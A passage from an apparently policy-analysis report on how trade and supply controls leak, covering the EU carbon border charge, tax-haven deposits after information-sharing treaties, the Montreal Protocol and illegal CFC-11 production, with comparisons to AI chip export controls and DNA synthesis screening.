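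Models can also underestimate leakage. Many assume that capital can't move between countries, although in practice it does. A steel plant lasts for decades, so a company may keep its European mill running while it builds the next one elsewhere. The small effects on trade so far are therefore weak evidence of what will happen as the EU's free permits end.

### How the EU charge works

A border adjustment is a charge on imports meant to match the cost that a domestic rule puts on local producers. The EU calls its version the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. It covers iron and steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity, which together make up about 3 percent of EU imports.

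The EU importer pays the charge but may pass the cost back to the foreign producer by demanding a lower price. Importers that bring in no more than 50 tons of covered goods a year are exempt. *The State of Border Carbon Adjustments 2026* (Triplicane, Cosbey and colleagues, 2026) reports that this spares about 182,000 more importers than the previous exemption did, while the charge still covers 99 percent of the relevant emissions.

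An importer declares the emissions from making its goods and buys certificates to cover those emissions. The certificate price follows the price in the EU carbon market. If the importer lacks data from the producer, it can use a standard figure for the product and country. The EU adds a markup to most of these figures, rising to 30 percent by 2028, to encourage producers to measure their actual emissions.

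Suppose a company imports 1,000 tons of steel, and making each ton emitted two tons of carbon dioxide. At €80 per ton of carbon dioxide, the full charge is €160,000. If the foreign mill has already paid a carbon price of €20 a ton at home, the importer can deduct €40,000 and owes €120,000. Only an explicit carbon price, such as a tax or a permit price, qualifies for this deduction. If the mill instead spends €40,000 to meet a pollution standard, the importer can't deduct that spending, but the charge is lower if the mill's emissions fall.

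Importers don't face the full charge yet, because European producers still get free permits. As the EU withdraws them, the charge rises from 2.5 percent of covered emissions at the start to all of them by 2034, according to Carbon Market Watch's *EU's CBAM will help Asian economies step up their carbon market ambitions* (2025). The first certificates go on sale in February 2027, and payment for 2026 imports is due that September, so nobody can yet measure how much leakage the charge prevents.

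The border charge leaves some gaps. European steelmakers get no refund on exports, so they still compete abroad against mills that pay nothing for carbon. A European carmaker pays more for steel, while a foreign rival can make a car from untaxed steel and sell it in the EU without paying the charge. To address this, the European Commission has proposed extending the charge to about 180 more products from 2028, including vehicles and machinery.

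The charge also can't prevent leakage through fuel prices. Boeters and Bollen explain that taxing imported steel has no systematic effect on a foreign power station's use of coal that has become cheaper. The fall from 40 to 15 percent in the Potsdam model therefore looks rather large if Böhringer and Rosendahl are right that fuel prices cause most leakage. One possible explanation is that importers switch to cleaner foreign suppliers, which would lower emissions abroad and offset some of the fuel effect.

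### Sending the cleanest goods to Europe

In the OECD simulation, leakage falls below zero because importers switch to suppliers in cleaner countries. That result depends on foreign production becoming cleaner overall. A foreign company may instead be able to avoid most of the charge by selling its cleaner goods where the charge applies and its dirtier goods elsewhere.

Suppose a company abroad has two steel mills, each making a million tons a year. The newer one emits half a ton of carbon dioxide per ton of steel and the older one emits two tons. The company sells half its output to Europe, drawn equally from both mills. After the charge takes effect, it sends Europe all the steel from the newer mill and sells the older mill's steel at home. The emissions from making Europe's imports fall from 1.25 million tons to half a million, but the two mills still emit a total of 2.5 million tons.

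This practice, known as resource shuffling, requires no false documents. The OECD warns that it would reduce the charge's effect on world emissions. It works best where a country has both clean and dirty plants and Europe buys only a modest share of their output. If Europe bought nearly all of it, the company would have nowhere else to sell the dirty steel.

*Carbon Border Adjustments* (Dechezleprêtre, Haramboure and colleagues, 2025) puts emissions from aluminum at 3 to 16 tons per ton of metal, depending mainly on the smelter's energy source. That range would give exporters plenty of room for shuffling if the EU charge covered emissions from electricity, but it currently does so only for cement and fertilizers. An importer of aluminum made with coal power therefore doesn't pay for most of the extra emissions, and the smelter has less reason to shuffle its sales or find cleaner power.

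### Which countries have responded

The credit for foreign carbon prices gives other governments a financial reason to adopt a carbon price, since if their exporters will bear the cost anyway, they may prefer to collect the money themselves rather than leave it to the EU. The charge is more flexible than the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on trade with non-members, because a country without a carbon price can keep selling to the EU if its customers pay the charge.

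PIK's researchers say Brazil and Turkey are already responding to the charge with their own carbon prices. Turkey's response is easier to explain, because it supplies 11 percent of the EU's covered imports, second only to China. Brazil supplies just 2 percent, so the charge is probably only one of its reasons. Triplicane and colleagues also say South Korea and India are developing their carbon pricing or emissions rules, and that Serbia began taxing carbon-intensive imports in 2026. Britain will introduce its own border charge in January 2027.

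Clausing, Elkerbout and colleagues (2024) found in *How Carbon Border Adjustments Might Drive Global Climate Policy Momentum* that carbon pricing had spread abroad, especially since the EU turned to a border charge. The timing supports a link between the two, but many governments were also adopting climate targets during those years, so it's hard to know which of them would have priced carbon without the charge.

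The Potsdam model predicts that Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would join the EU in pricing carbon, increasing the cut in world emissions to 691 million tons. Canada and South Korea already have carbon markets, so joining would presumably mean charging more. China would join only if the price were below $20 a ton. An earlier version of the study, *The Potential of Carbon Border Adjustments to Foster Climate Cooperation* (Beaufils, Wanner and Wenz, 2024), found that China, India and Russia would stay out even if the EU extended the charge to more goods.

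Countries' exposure to the charge also varies widely. Covered goods sold to the EU make up about 27 percent of Montenegro's exports, mostly electricity, and about 9 percent of Mozambique's, almost all from one aluminum smelter. These countries have strong reasons to respond but emit little, while a large economy with many other customers has less to lose.

A government can also adopt a carbon price that costs its factories very little. Global Climate Policy Project's *Putting Climate Coalitions into Practice* (2026) compares official prices with what steelmakers pay after free permits and other relief. Official prices in the EU and China differ by $75 a ton, but actual costs differ by only about $35, partly because European mills also receive free permits. The EU credits only what a producer has effectively paid, so it has to check more than whether a country has formally adopted a carbon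 price, much as treaty bodies have to check more than membership.

### How far the comparison with chips and DNA goes

Carbon prices and input controls both create business for producers in countries without the rule, and in both cases bringing in large producers usually helps more than adding many small ones. Resource shuffling also closely resembles what a DNA provider does when it screens only its American orders carefully.

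But a border charge works only on goods imported into the market that imposes it. The EU can charge for foreign steel because European builders want to buy it. When Huawei sells an AI chip to a Chinese data center, the chip never crosses an American or European border, so there is no import to charge. The United States has to rely on its control over tools and suppliers instead. DNA is more like steel, because an import rule could cover American laboratories' orders from foreign suppliers, though not orders where both the buyer and the supplier are abroad.

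Carbon leakage also differs from the leakage of dangerous inputs in the harm it does. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, and each additional ton does about as much as the one before, so if 15 percent of a cut leaks, the policy keeps 85 percent of its climate benefit. With a dangerous input, one diverted order may do all the harm the control was meant to prevent. A DNA screening system that stopped 99 percent of dangerous orders could still fail completely if someone used one of the remaining orders to start a pandemic.

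Dangerous orders may also be more common among the DNA orders that leak than among all orders, because a person whom several providers have refused has a particular reason to find one that doesn't screen. A builder who switches to foreign steel, by contrast, is looking for a lower price, and the foreign steel does no special harm.

AI chips resemble carbon more closely on this point. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so a few hundred smuggled ones do limited harm, and halving smuggling would still help.

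## Bank secrecy: where deposits went when most havens signed

Governments have long tried to tax money that their residents keep in foreign banks. When countries agree to share bank information, depositors can move their money to a country that doesn't share. This is the same kind of displacement that input controls face, although sharing information is not itself an input control. The movement of deposits is unusually well recorded, because countries joined the agreements at known dates and banks reported every quarter how much money the residents of each country held in each tax haven.

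A tax haven here is a place whose banks hold foreigners' money without telling the tax authorities in the owners' home countries. If a French resident deposits money in a French bank, the bank reports the interest to the French tax office. For decades Swiss banks did not report such interest, so the depositor could leave it off a tax return with little risk.

### The treaties of 2009

In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on sharing bank information. By the end of the year the havens had signed more than 300. Almost a third of these were with other havens and did not help any country collect taxes.

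The treaties were also weak, because a haven had to answer a request only if it concerned a specific taxpayer whom the other government already had good reason to suspect. The United States made 894 such requests under all its tax treaties from 2006 to 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, studied how depositors responded to the treaties. The Bank for International Settlements gave them confidential figures on deposits in 13 havens from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. They could see, for example, how much French residents held in Swiss banks each quarter. They compared how deposits changed after a country and a haven signed a treaty with how they changed over the same period for pairs that had no treaty.

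A treaty reduced deposits by about 11 percent. Some of the money belonged to companies that the treaties did not affect. If tax evaders owned half of the deposits, as the researchers assume, their deposits fell by about 22 percent. The same test showed no effect on deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion. A general decline in the havens that signed therefore probably does not explain the drop.

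Depositors seem to have brought little of the money home. Total deposits in 18 havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, but their distribution changed. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the international standard and lost 15 percent of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60 percent. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2 percent in every haven with which it had no treaty, but brought no increase in havens with which it had one.

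These estimates give a rough leakage rate. Suppose French residents hold €100 million in havens, including €10 million in Switzerland. A treaty with Switzerland reduces the Swiss deposits by 11 to 14 percent, or €1.1 million to €1.4 million, depending on the version of the test. Deposits in the other havens rise by about 1.2 percent of €90 million, or €1.1 million. The leakage rate is therefore between about 80 and 100 percent. The margin of error is wide because the estimates are averages across pairs of very different sizes.

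The study is also limited to deposits, although foreigners kept about three quarters of their Swiss funds in shares and bonds. Almost a quarter of haven deposits belonged on paper to other havens, mostly because depositors used shell companies. When the researchers controlled for each country's and each haven's circumstances in each year, they still found a modest fall in deposits but could no longer detect the shift to other havens.

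Secret recordings that later became public show the motive directly in one French case. After France and Switzerland agreed to share information, one of France's richest people and a wealth manager discussed two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. The manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France.

Depositors could also have left their money in place and started paying tax on it. In Switzerland, the share of interest that EU residents declared rose, but no faster for countries with a new treaty than for those without one. The OECD reported almost €14 billion in extra tax from offshore account holders between 2009 and 2011. Johannesen and Zucman calculate that this implies about $350 billion in newly disclosed assets, out of roughly $6 trillion that households held in havens.

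### Automatic exchange and the American exception

In 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard, which lets tax authorities receive account information without first suspecting the account holder. Banks identify accounts that belong to foreign residents and report them every year to the local tax authority, which passes the information to the account holder's home country. Countries join through one multilateral agreement instead of negotiating thousands of separate treaties.

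The first exchanges took place in 2017. Tax Journal reports that governments exchanged information on 47 million accounts in 2018 and 84 million in 2019. By 2023 they were exchanging information on 111 million accounts, holding about €11 trillion, according to Baselgia (2023). More than 100 countries now take part, including all the large offshore centers except the United States.

The United States has its own law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which makes foreign banks report on American customers. The United States sends less information in return, and only to countries with a reciprocal agreement. American banks also don't have to identify the person behind a company's account, so a Brazilian who opens an account through a shell company may stay hidden even if Brazil receives American data.

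Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, found that the standard reduced deposits in havens by 11.5 percent. They estimated the short-term fall at about $45 billion and the increase in deposits in the United States at about $55 billion. They compared havens with other countries, and the United States with other non-haven countries, using data up to the third quarter of 2017.

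The timing makes relocation to the United States plausible, but the two amounts don't show that the same money moved. American deposits rose by more than haven deposits fell, so some of the increase must have come from elsewhere. The American result also rests on one country, and anything else that attracted foreign money at the time, such as higher interest rates, could have contributed. In the working-paper version, Casi and colleagues say they lacked good enough data to study directly how much money returned to depositors' home countries.

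### How much evasion is left

Deposits are a poorer guide to evasion under automatic exchange, because money can stay in Switzerland and still become visible to the tax office. *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001-2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that households held about $13 trillion offshore in 2023, or around 10 percent of world GDP, roughly the same share as in 2001. But owners hid 90 to 95 percent of offshore wealth from tax authorities in 2007 and 2008, whereas a study of Danish residents found that only 17 percent of their foreign wealth was still hidden under automatic exchange.

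Denmark has a capable tax authority, so its figure is probably better than most. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that offshore evasion worldwide fell by a factor of about three in ten years. Sarfo (2023), citing the same research, reports that about a quarter of offshore household wealth still escapes tax. Oxfam (2026) uses the report to estimate that $3.55 trillion went untaxed in 2024.

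The location of the wealth has changed too. Switzerland's share fell from almost half before the 2008 financial crisis to 22 percent in 2023, while the American share rose from 2 percent in 2001 to 10 percent. Hong Kong and Britain now hold about 20 percent each. Both take part in the standard, so their larger shares do not reflect a move to holdouts. Faye and colleagues think economic growth in Asia explains much of the shift there.

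Coverage is much thinner for poorer countries. Godar and Vergara (2026), in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, estimate how much of each region's offshore wealth lies outside any automatic exchange:

| Owners' region | Share outside automatic exchange |
|---|---|
| Middle East and North Africa | 48% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 37% |
| East Asia and Pacific | 26% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 24% |
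| South Asia | 12% |
| Europe, Central Asia and North America | Close to zero |

Many poorer governments can't meet the standard's data protection rules or afford to report, so they don't receive reports about their own residents. Godar and Vergara suggest giving the poorest countries information without requiring any in return. The table also understates the problem for Latin America, because its residents keep 44 percent of their offshore wealth in the United States. If American reporting reveals almost nothing, the share outside effective exchange rises from 24 to 56 percent.

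Joining the standard doesn't guarantee good reporting either. Bomare and Collin, in *When Bankers Become Informants*, used leaked records from a bank on the Isle of Man, which takes part in the standard. The rules exempted the bank from reporting 81 percent of the wealth owned by residents of participating countries and left that to smaller entities. One bank may not be typical, but if the smaller entities fail to report, the money stays hidden without moving to a country that hasn't joined.

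### Why the last haven costs the most

Elsayyad and Konrad (2012), in *Fighting multiple tax havens*, modeled what happens when governments close havens one at a time. Competition for customers keeps havens' fees low. Each closure removes a competitor, so secrecy can become more profitable for the remaining havens and harder for them to give up.

The model has one large country and two havens. The country offers to pay each haven to close. Some depositors will use only one particular haven, perhaps because of its language or location, while others choose whichever is cheapest. No haven can charge more than the tax its customers avoid.

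The same reasoning applies to five equal havens. Suppose each has $10 billion from loyal customers, another $50 billion goes to whichever haven is cheapest, and the annual tax is 2 percent of deposits. A haven can always charge its loyal customers the full 2 percent and earn $200 million. It could cut its fee to attract the mobile $50 billion, but the others can do the same. At a fee below one third of a percent, it would earn less than $200 million even if it won all the mobile money. Competition therefore holds each haven's average earnings to $200 million.

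This remains true with four, three or two havens, because two are enough to compete for the mobile money. Each of the first four therefore accepts $200 million a year to close. The fifth then has no competitor and can charge 2 percent on $60 billion, so it asks for $1.2 billion a year, more than the other four combined. Closing all five this way costs $2 billion a year.

Now suppose the country promises to pay each haven $200 million, but only if all five close. No haven can hope to be the sole survivor, so each may as well accept, and the total is $1 billion. In general, if there are *n* equal havens, each with loyal money *h*, and *m* is the mobile money and *r* the tax rate, the costs are:

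**All at once: *n·h·r***

**One at a time: *(n·h + m)·r***

The difference is *m·r*, or $1 billion in the example. Closing the havens one at a time costs $2 billion, as much as the country gains by taxing the $100 billion that comes home at 2 percent. Its residents also lose the low fees they used to pay. Elsayyad and Konrad find that one-at-a-time offers are never worthwhile in their model. The calculation above assumes that the havens don't look ahead, but a haven that expects the others to close has a reason to refuse an early offer and wait.

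In the model, the joint offer is cheaper only under certain conditions:

- Some money must be mobile. If *m* is zero, the havens don't compete and the order makes no difference.
- The offer must depend on every haven accepting, and the havens must believe that the country won't settle for four.
- No new haven can open. The model fixes the number, but in practice another country could enter once secrecy became more profitable.

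Even then, all the havens might refuse because each expects another to refuse. Elsayyad and Konrad suggest removing that reason to refuse with a small payment to any haven that accepts when others don't.

If a joint offer is impossible, they recommend first closing the haven with the most money from loyal customers. Suppose there are two havens, with $20 billion and $10 billion from loyal customers, and the mobile money and tax are as before. Closing the larger first costs $400 million for that haven and $1.2 billion for the other, a total of $1.6 billion. In the reverse order the total is about $1.74 billion, because the larger haven has no competitor left when the country buys it out.

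In practice, governments usually threaten havens rather than pay them. Elsayyad and Konrad use payments for simplicity, but threats can also put a greater burden on the governments making them as the holdout's profits rise. *Rethinking the United States's Approach to Fighting Tax Evasion* proposes a withholding penalty like FATCA's to press countries and banks to join the common standard. That might work on a small haven, but the largest holdout is the United States, and few governments could bear the consequences of penalizing it.

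### What carries over to chemicals, chips and DNA

A remaining supplier gains bargaining power whenever buyers have few alternatives. This may partly explain why Russia pays China so much more for listed goods than other customers do, although it paid a premium before the war too. A maker of drug precursors could likewise charge more as others withdrew, but the increase would be limited if laboratories could switch to other chemicals.

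The lesson about acting together applies most directly to chipmaking machines. Only a few governments have major suppliers, so they can reach a joint agreement more easily than dozens of havens could. If the Dutch and Japanese controls had taken effect on the same day as the American ones, Chinese foundries would have had no gap in which to stock up on machines.

DNA providers differ from havens in that almost all their income comes from lawful customers. A haven gives up much of its business when it ends secrecy, but a provider that starts screening loses only the few dangerous orders and perhaps some customers who dislike the delay. It should therefore take fairly little to persuade the last provider to screen.

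The bank results should not be used to forecast how much chemical or chip production will move, because money is easier to move. A depositor can send money from Zurich to Singapore with one instruction, and the receiving bank doesn't have to build anything. Chemicals have to be physically shipped across borders, and a country without advanced chip factories needs years to build them. DNA is closer to money, since a customer can order it online and receive it in a small parcel.

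Even when customers can move easily, most may stay. After 2009, most tax evaders seem to have left their deposits where they were, perhaps because the treaties gave them little to fear by requiring a specific suspicion before a haven shared bank information. If few customers leave DNA providers that start screening, it could also be because the screening is too weak to bother them.

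## How close to universal each regime has to be

The share of states that have joined a regime is a poor guide to whether its controls will work. Almost every state has joined the 1988 drug convention, yet traffickers still get precursors through members that don't check the buyers. The United States is the only large holdout from the system for exchanging bank information, but its absence matters more than the absence of dozens of small states would.

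The share of world supply a regime covers is a better guide, but it can also mislead if outside suppliers can expand quickly or a dangerous user needs very little of the input.

### How much outside supply a control can tolerate

The leakage formula for a coalition that restricts supply, derived earlier for carbon, also applies to chemicals, chips and DNA:

**L = s·e / (s·e + d)**

Here s is the outside share of world supply. When the price rises by 1 percent, outside suppliers expand by e percent and buyers cut their purchases by d percent.

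Suppose d is 0.3. If outsiders have 20 percent of supply and e is 2, leakage is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or 57 percent. If outsiders have only 5 percent of supply but can expand much more easily, so that e is 10, leakage is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 63 percent. Leakage is slightly higher in the second case even though coverage has risen from 80 to 95 percent. Outsiders' ability to expand matters as much as their share, because the formula multiplies the two.

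Rearranging the formula gives the largest outside share that keeps leakage at a chosen level:

**s = d·L / (e·(1 − L))**

If a government will accept leakage of 25 percent and d is still 0.3, it needs the following coverage.

| Outside supply elasticity (e) | Largest outside share | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 5% | 95% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% |

Nobody has measured these elasticities for precursors, chips or DNA, but the cases suggest a rough order. A country without advanced chip factories needs years to build them, so e starts close to zero and grows over time. Chemical factories already exist in many countries, and a DNA provider can take one more order the same day. Chip resellers can also expand quickly because they only have to place larger orders, so they can weaken a chip control much sooner than new factories can. Megaspeed, for example, imported at least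 136,000 Nvidia chips within about three years of its founding.

Mexican laboratories could replace ephedrine with P-2-P, so their demand for ephedrine was probably quite elastic. A high demand elasticity, d, reduces leakage in the formula, but here the reduction would mean only that the laboratories had switched to P-2-P.

### What one dangerous user needs

The formula describes a market in which buyers respond to prices. Someone who wants DNA for a weapon is unlikely to give up because it costs 10 percent more, so d is close to zero and leakage approaches 100 percent however small the outside share. For that buyer, the better test is whether uncontrolled suppliers can deliver the quantity needed.

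In the earlier paint chemical example, the man needs only 5 percent of country C's output. Even if C's industry shrank by 90 percent, it would still make twice what he needs. Scarcity alone would stop him only if coverage rose above 99 percent.

Fentanyl makers need even less. A country with a negligible share of the chemical trade could still supply the three tons of precursor that authorities stopped in March 2025. The quantity of DNA needed is a gram or less, which almost any provider can make.

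AI chips are different because a leading developer needs at least tens of thousands of them. To get 100,000 H100s in 2025, a Chinese laboratory would have had to compete with every other buyer for about a fifth of the computing power that smugglers brought into China that year, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

Large quantities also take many transactions, which adds to the risk of being caught. Suppose each smuggled shipment has a 2 percent chance of exposing the whole operation. A laboratory that buys 100,000 chips in lots of 500 needs 200 shipments, and its chance of completing them all without exposure is 0.98^200, or about 2 percent. Someone who needs only one DNA order, with the same risk of exposure, has a 98 percent chance of avoiding it.

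This protection depends on keeping each consignment small. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case describe three weeks of shipments containing roughly 16,000 chips. If a smuggler could send that many in one consignment, seven consignments would be enough, and the chance of avoiding exposure would be 87 percent. Exposure also doesn't recover chips that have already arrived. A leaky chip regime can limit the size of a cluster and delay it, but it can't keep the number of chips at zero.

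A single lax DNA provider may be enough to defeat the system. If 199 of the roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA screened their orders, and each stopped nine dangerous orders out of ten, an attacker who chose a company at random would succeed about 10 percent of the time. An attacker who knew which company didn't screen would almost always succeed. Screening therefore has to be universal if attackers can identify the lax companies.

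If attackers have to guess which companies don't screen, getting the last few companies to screen matters less than how well the others do it. If screening fails one time in ten, then once more than about 91 percent of companies screen, an attacker who picks a company at random is more likely to succeed because of a screening error than because the company doesn't screen. In one disputed test, 12 of 13 consortium members shipped the fragments. If real screening were that poor, the share of companies that screen would hardly matter.

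### The cases side by side

The table puts these measures next to what happened in each case. The gaps include members that don't enforce the control.

| Case | Coverage | Main gaps | Quantity one user needs | Time to build new supply | Speed of displacement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine precursors | 191 states in the treaty, 122 governments ask for notifications | Weak enforcement, as in Myanmar | Tons | None where factories exist | Supply recovered in 4 to 18 months (California, 1995) | Temporary shortages, then new routes and chemicals |
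| Fentanyl precursors | Same treaty, seven fentanyl precursors listed | China (late listings), India | A few tons or less | None where factories exist | About a year after China's 2019 ban | Production moved to Mexico; a later shortage has a disputed cause |
| Chemical weapons precursors | 193 states, of which 37 declare relevant activity | Four non-members; Syria while a member | Thousands of tons for Iraq, far less for a small group | Several years (Iraq) | Unknown | Declared stockpiles destroyed, though few states wanted them |
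| AI chips: new production | Virtually all high-end chips at first | China | Tens of thousands of chips or more | Years | Gradual since 2022 | Chinese output is growing but short of demand |
| AI chips: resale and rental | Wide legal reach, few checks after sale | Middlemen and data centers in Southeast Asia | Same | None | Within three months (H20 ban, 2025) | Smuggled chips were about a third of China's total by the end of 2025 |
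| Electronics for Russia | 39 coalition members, over half of prewar supply | China, Hong Kong, Turkey, UAE | A tiny share of world trade | None for resold goods | Two to five months | About half the lost trade replaced, at higher prices |
| DNA synthesis | A claimed 80% of capacity, at most 17% of gene-length companies | Providers with no duty to screen | A gram or less | None, since hundreds of providers exist | None observed | No known attack, so no real test |
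| Carbon emissions | The EU and other places with a carbon price | Countries with a low price or none | No threshold | Long, since plants last for decades | Slow so far | About 13% leakage through trade in steel and cement |
| Bank deposits | Over 100 countries | The United States | No threshold | None | Within about two years of the 2009 treaties | Offshore evasion down by a factor of about three |

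The number of members predicts very little about how well these regimes work. The drug convention has almost as many as the chemical weapons treaty, but its record is much worse, mainly because traffickers want precursors and few governments want nerve gas. The time needed to build new supply seems to be a better predictor. Displacement usually took between a few months and two years where buyers could turn to existing factories, traders or banks, and was slower where someone had to build new plants. Nine cases are too few to prove a rule, and carbon prices have been low enough to explain part of the slow response to them.

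### Smuggled chips and DNA from abroad

A laboratory that gets chips through Malaysia and a customer who orders DNA from a foreign provider that doesn't screen orders are both using a lenient country to avoid a strict one, but the goods come from different places. Malaysia doesn't make advanced AI chips, so a smuggler there is reselling chips that TSMC almost certainly made and a known company sold. Somebody under American jurisdiction had a chance to stop that first sale. DNA ordered abroad may never have been in a country that requires screening. The provider makes it locally from a sequence sent over the internet, so better checks on American companies' sales don't affect it.

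Governments can also put more pressure on chip companies than on DNA providers. Nvidia, TSMC and the server makers all depend on the United States in some way, and data centers in Southeast Asia want future chips. The US government can threaten to cut off that supply without persuading every government in the region. Conditions on American purchases put similar pressure on DNA providers with many American customers, but if a provider sells only in its own region, only its own government can put pressure on it.

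A customs officer who opens the right box can recognize a server but not a dangerous DNA sequence, so the DNA check has to happen before synthesis. Chip rental is also hard to detect at the border, because only data and software cross it, but inspectors can still visit the data center.

The main task for chips is to track them after they are sold, which requires cooperation from a few companies and the main transit states. For DNA, the task is to ensure a check before each sale, wherever the provider is.

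### Weakest links

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of what each person or country contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount available equals the smallest contribution, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest. If three countries contribute 5, 5 and 1, the total is 11 under the sum rule, 1 under the weakest-link rule and 5 under the best-shot rule.

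In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Scott Barrett classifies defense against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in any country threatens all the others. The effect of emission cuts depends on their total across countries, because a ton counts the same wherever it is cut.

DNA screening fits the weakest-link rule if attackers know which provider is the least careful. If they choose providers at random, the average level of screening matters, and the problem is closer to the sum rule. Chip controls are closer to the sum rule in either case, because every thousand chips kept from a laboratory makes its cluster smaller.

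Hirshleifer found that countries fall less far short of the ideal under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, because free riding is harder. If the country contributing least cuts its contribution further, its own protection falls by the full amount. Barrett is more pessimistic about bioterrorism. Each country gets only a fraction of the global benefit of prevention and can't count on the others, so governments will tend to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Both can be right, because the rule encourages effort only when every country is able and willing to do its part. If one country will contribute only 1 whatever happens, the others gain nothing by raising their contributions from 1 to 5.

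Some countries may also be willing to take part but unable to do so. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, notes that some countries couldn't eliminate smallpox without help from others. That help was hard to raise, even though the world gained more than 400 times what eradication cost. Outside assistance totaled about $98 million, while the Task Force chapter puts the benefits at $1.35 billion a year. A government without the staff to read precursor notifications or supervise a DNA provider would also need outside help, which would probably cost a modest amount.

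### How the Montreal Protocol brought every country in

The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Every country eventually joined, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, says members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. No other regime compared here has both full membership and a cut that large.

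The treaty restricts trade with non-members more than the chemical weapons treaty does. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, the current text of the rule, bans imports of controlled substances from non-members and exports to them. It also provides for bans on importing products that contain the substances and directs members not to subsidize exports of equipment that would help non-members make them. A country that accepts the rules for one substance but not another counts as a non-member for the second. The only exception is that members may trade with a non-member if they determine that it follows the rules fully and has submitted the data to show it.

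Barrett explains in the Task Force chapter that the threat was credible because the risk of displacement gave members a reason to carry it out. Refusing to trade hurts the country that refuses, so outsiders might doubt the threat, but members would suffer more by continuing to trade if CFC production was likely to move to non-members.

A ban of this kind works only once enough countries have joined. Suppose there are 100 identical countries, trade with each partner is worth 1 to a country, and staying outside the treaty saves it 30. Members and non-members don't trade with each other. If 65 of the other 99 have joined, a new member can trade with those 65, while an outsider can trade with only 34. Joining gains the country 31 in trade, which is more than the 30 it gives up. If only 64 have joined, the gain is 29 and the country stays out. Below this tipping point, members have a reason to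 leave, and above it outsiders have a reason to join.

The Protocol dealt with this by not taking effect until at least 11 countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* (Wagner, 2016) used ratification dates to estimate how governments influenced each other. According to *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), Wagner's results show that early members led others to join because of the trade restriction. This is much stronger evidence of such an effect than the dates on which states joined the chemical weapons treaty.

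Payments helped too. Developing countries had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer, so in 1990 members agreed to cover their extra costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and has since phased out about 720,000 tons of ozone-depleting substances, more than half of the total for all developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026). The timing of China's joining fits both the payments and the trade ban, so we can't tell from it which mattered more. In November 2026 members agreed on a $695 million fund to continue the payments from 2027 to 2029, with just over half of it new money.

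The Protocol was also an unusually easy case. Anomaly's 2009 review of Barrett's later book on public goods (*Book Review*) notes that CFCs had fairly cheap and effective substitutes. American officials estimated in 1988 that the treaty's cuts would bring the United States benefits worth 65 times their cost even if no other country acted. Few governments will expect a comparable return from acting alone on DNA screening or AI chip limits.

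Trade bans can also backfire. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, cooperation is harder to sustain if outsiders can retaliate with their own trade barriers, as China could with rare earths. They also ran laboratory games in which players could tie trade to a public good. Groups tried the link more often when any one player could impose it than when it needed a majority, but they were less likely to coordinate.

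For AI chips, a Montreal-style ban would add little pressure on China, because the United States already withholds the best chips and its allies withhold many of the machines. The ban would, however, add an offer to sell China these chips and machines if it accepted the same limits. For DNA, the ban, like purchase conditions, would have little effect on providers that sell only in their own countries.

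### Illegal CFC production inside a member state

Full membership of the Montreal Protocol did not prevent cheating. Governments reported that they had ended CFC production by the start of 2010. Scientists expected the concentration of CFC-11, one of these gases, to fall faster after that, but by 2013 it was falling more slowly. *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from NOAA, the American agency that runs one of the two global monitoring networks, gives the emissions before, during and after the slowdown.

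| Period | World emissions of CFC-11 (tons a year) | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| Elevated years, from 2014 | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

Eastern China accounted for roughly half of the increase, though the margins of error are wide. Old foam and cooling equipment also release CFC-11, so higher emissions alone did not prove that anyone was making more. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn, Rigby and colleagues, 2021) therefore also reports measurements of the raw material for CFC-11 and of another gas usually produced in the same process. Both gases followed a similar pattern to CFC-11, which points to new production after the ban.

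The motive is uncertain. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* reports that some foam makers may have gone back to CFC-11 when restrictions on its first replacements began in 2013. If so, restricting the replacements revived demand for the original chemical, as seems to have happened with ephedrine after the controls on P-2-P.

The trade ban did nothing to stop production inside a member state. Scientists detected that production by measuring the air, so they didn't have to rely on any government's honesty. They announced the problem in 2018, and their findings led China to crack down, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. By 2019 emissions had returned to about their earlier level, and the damage to the ozone layer is probably small.

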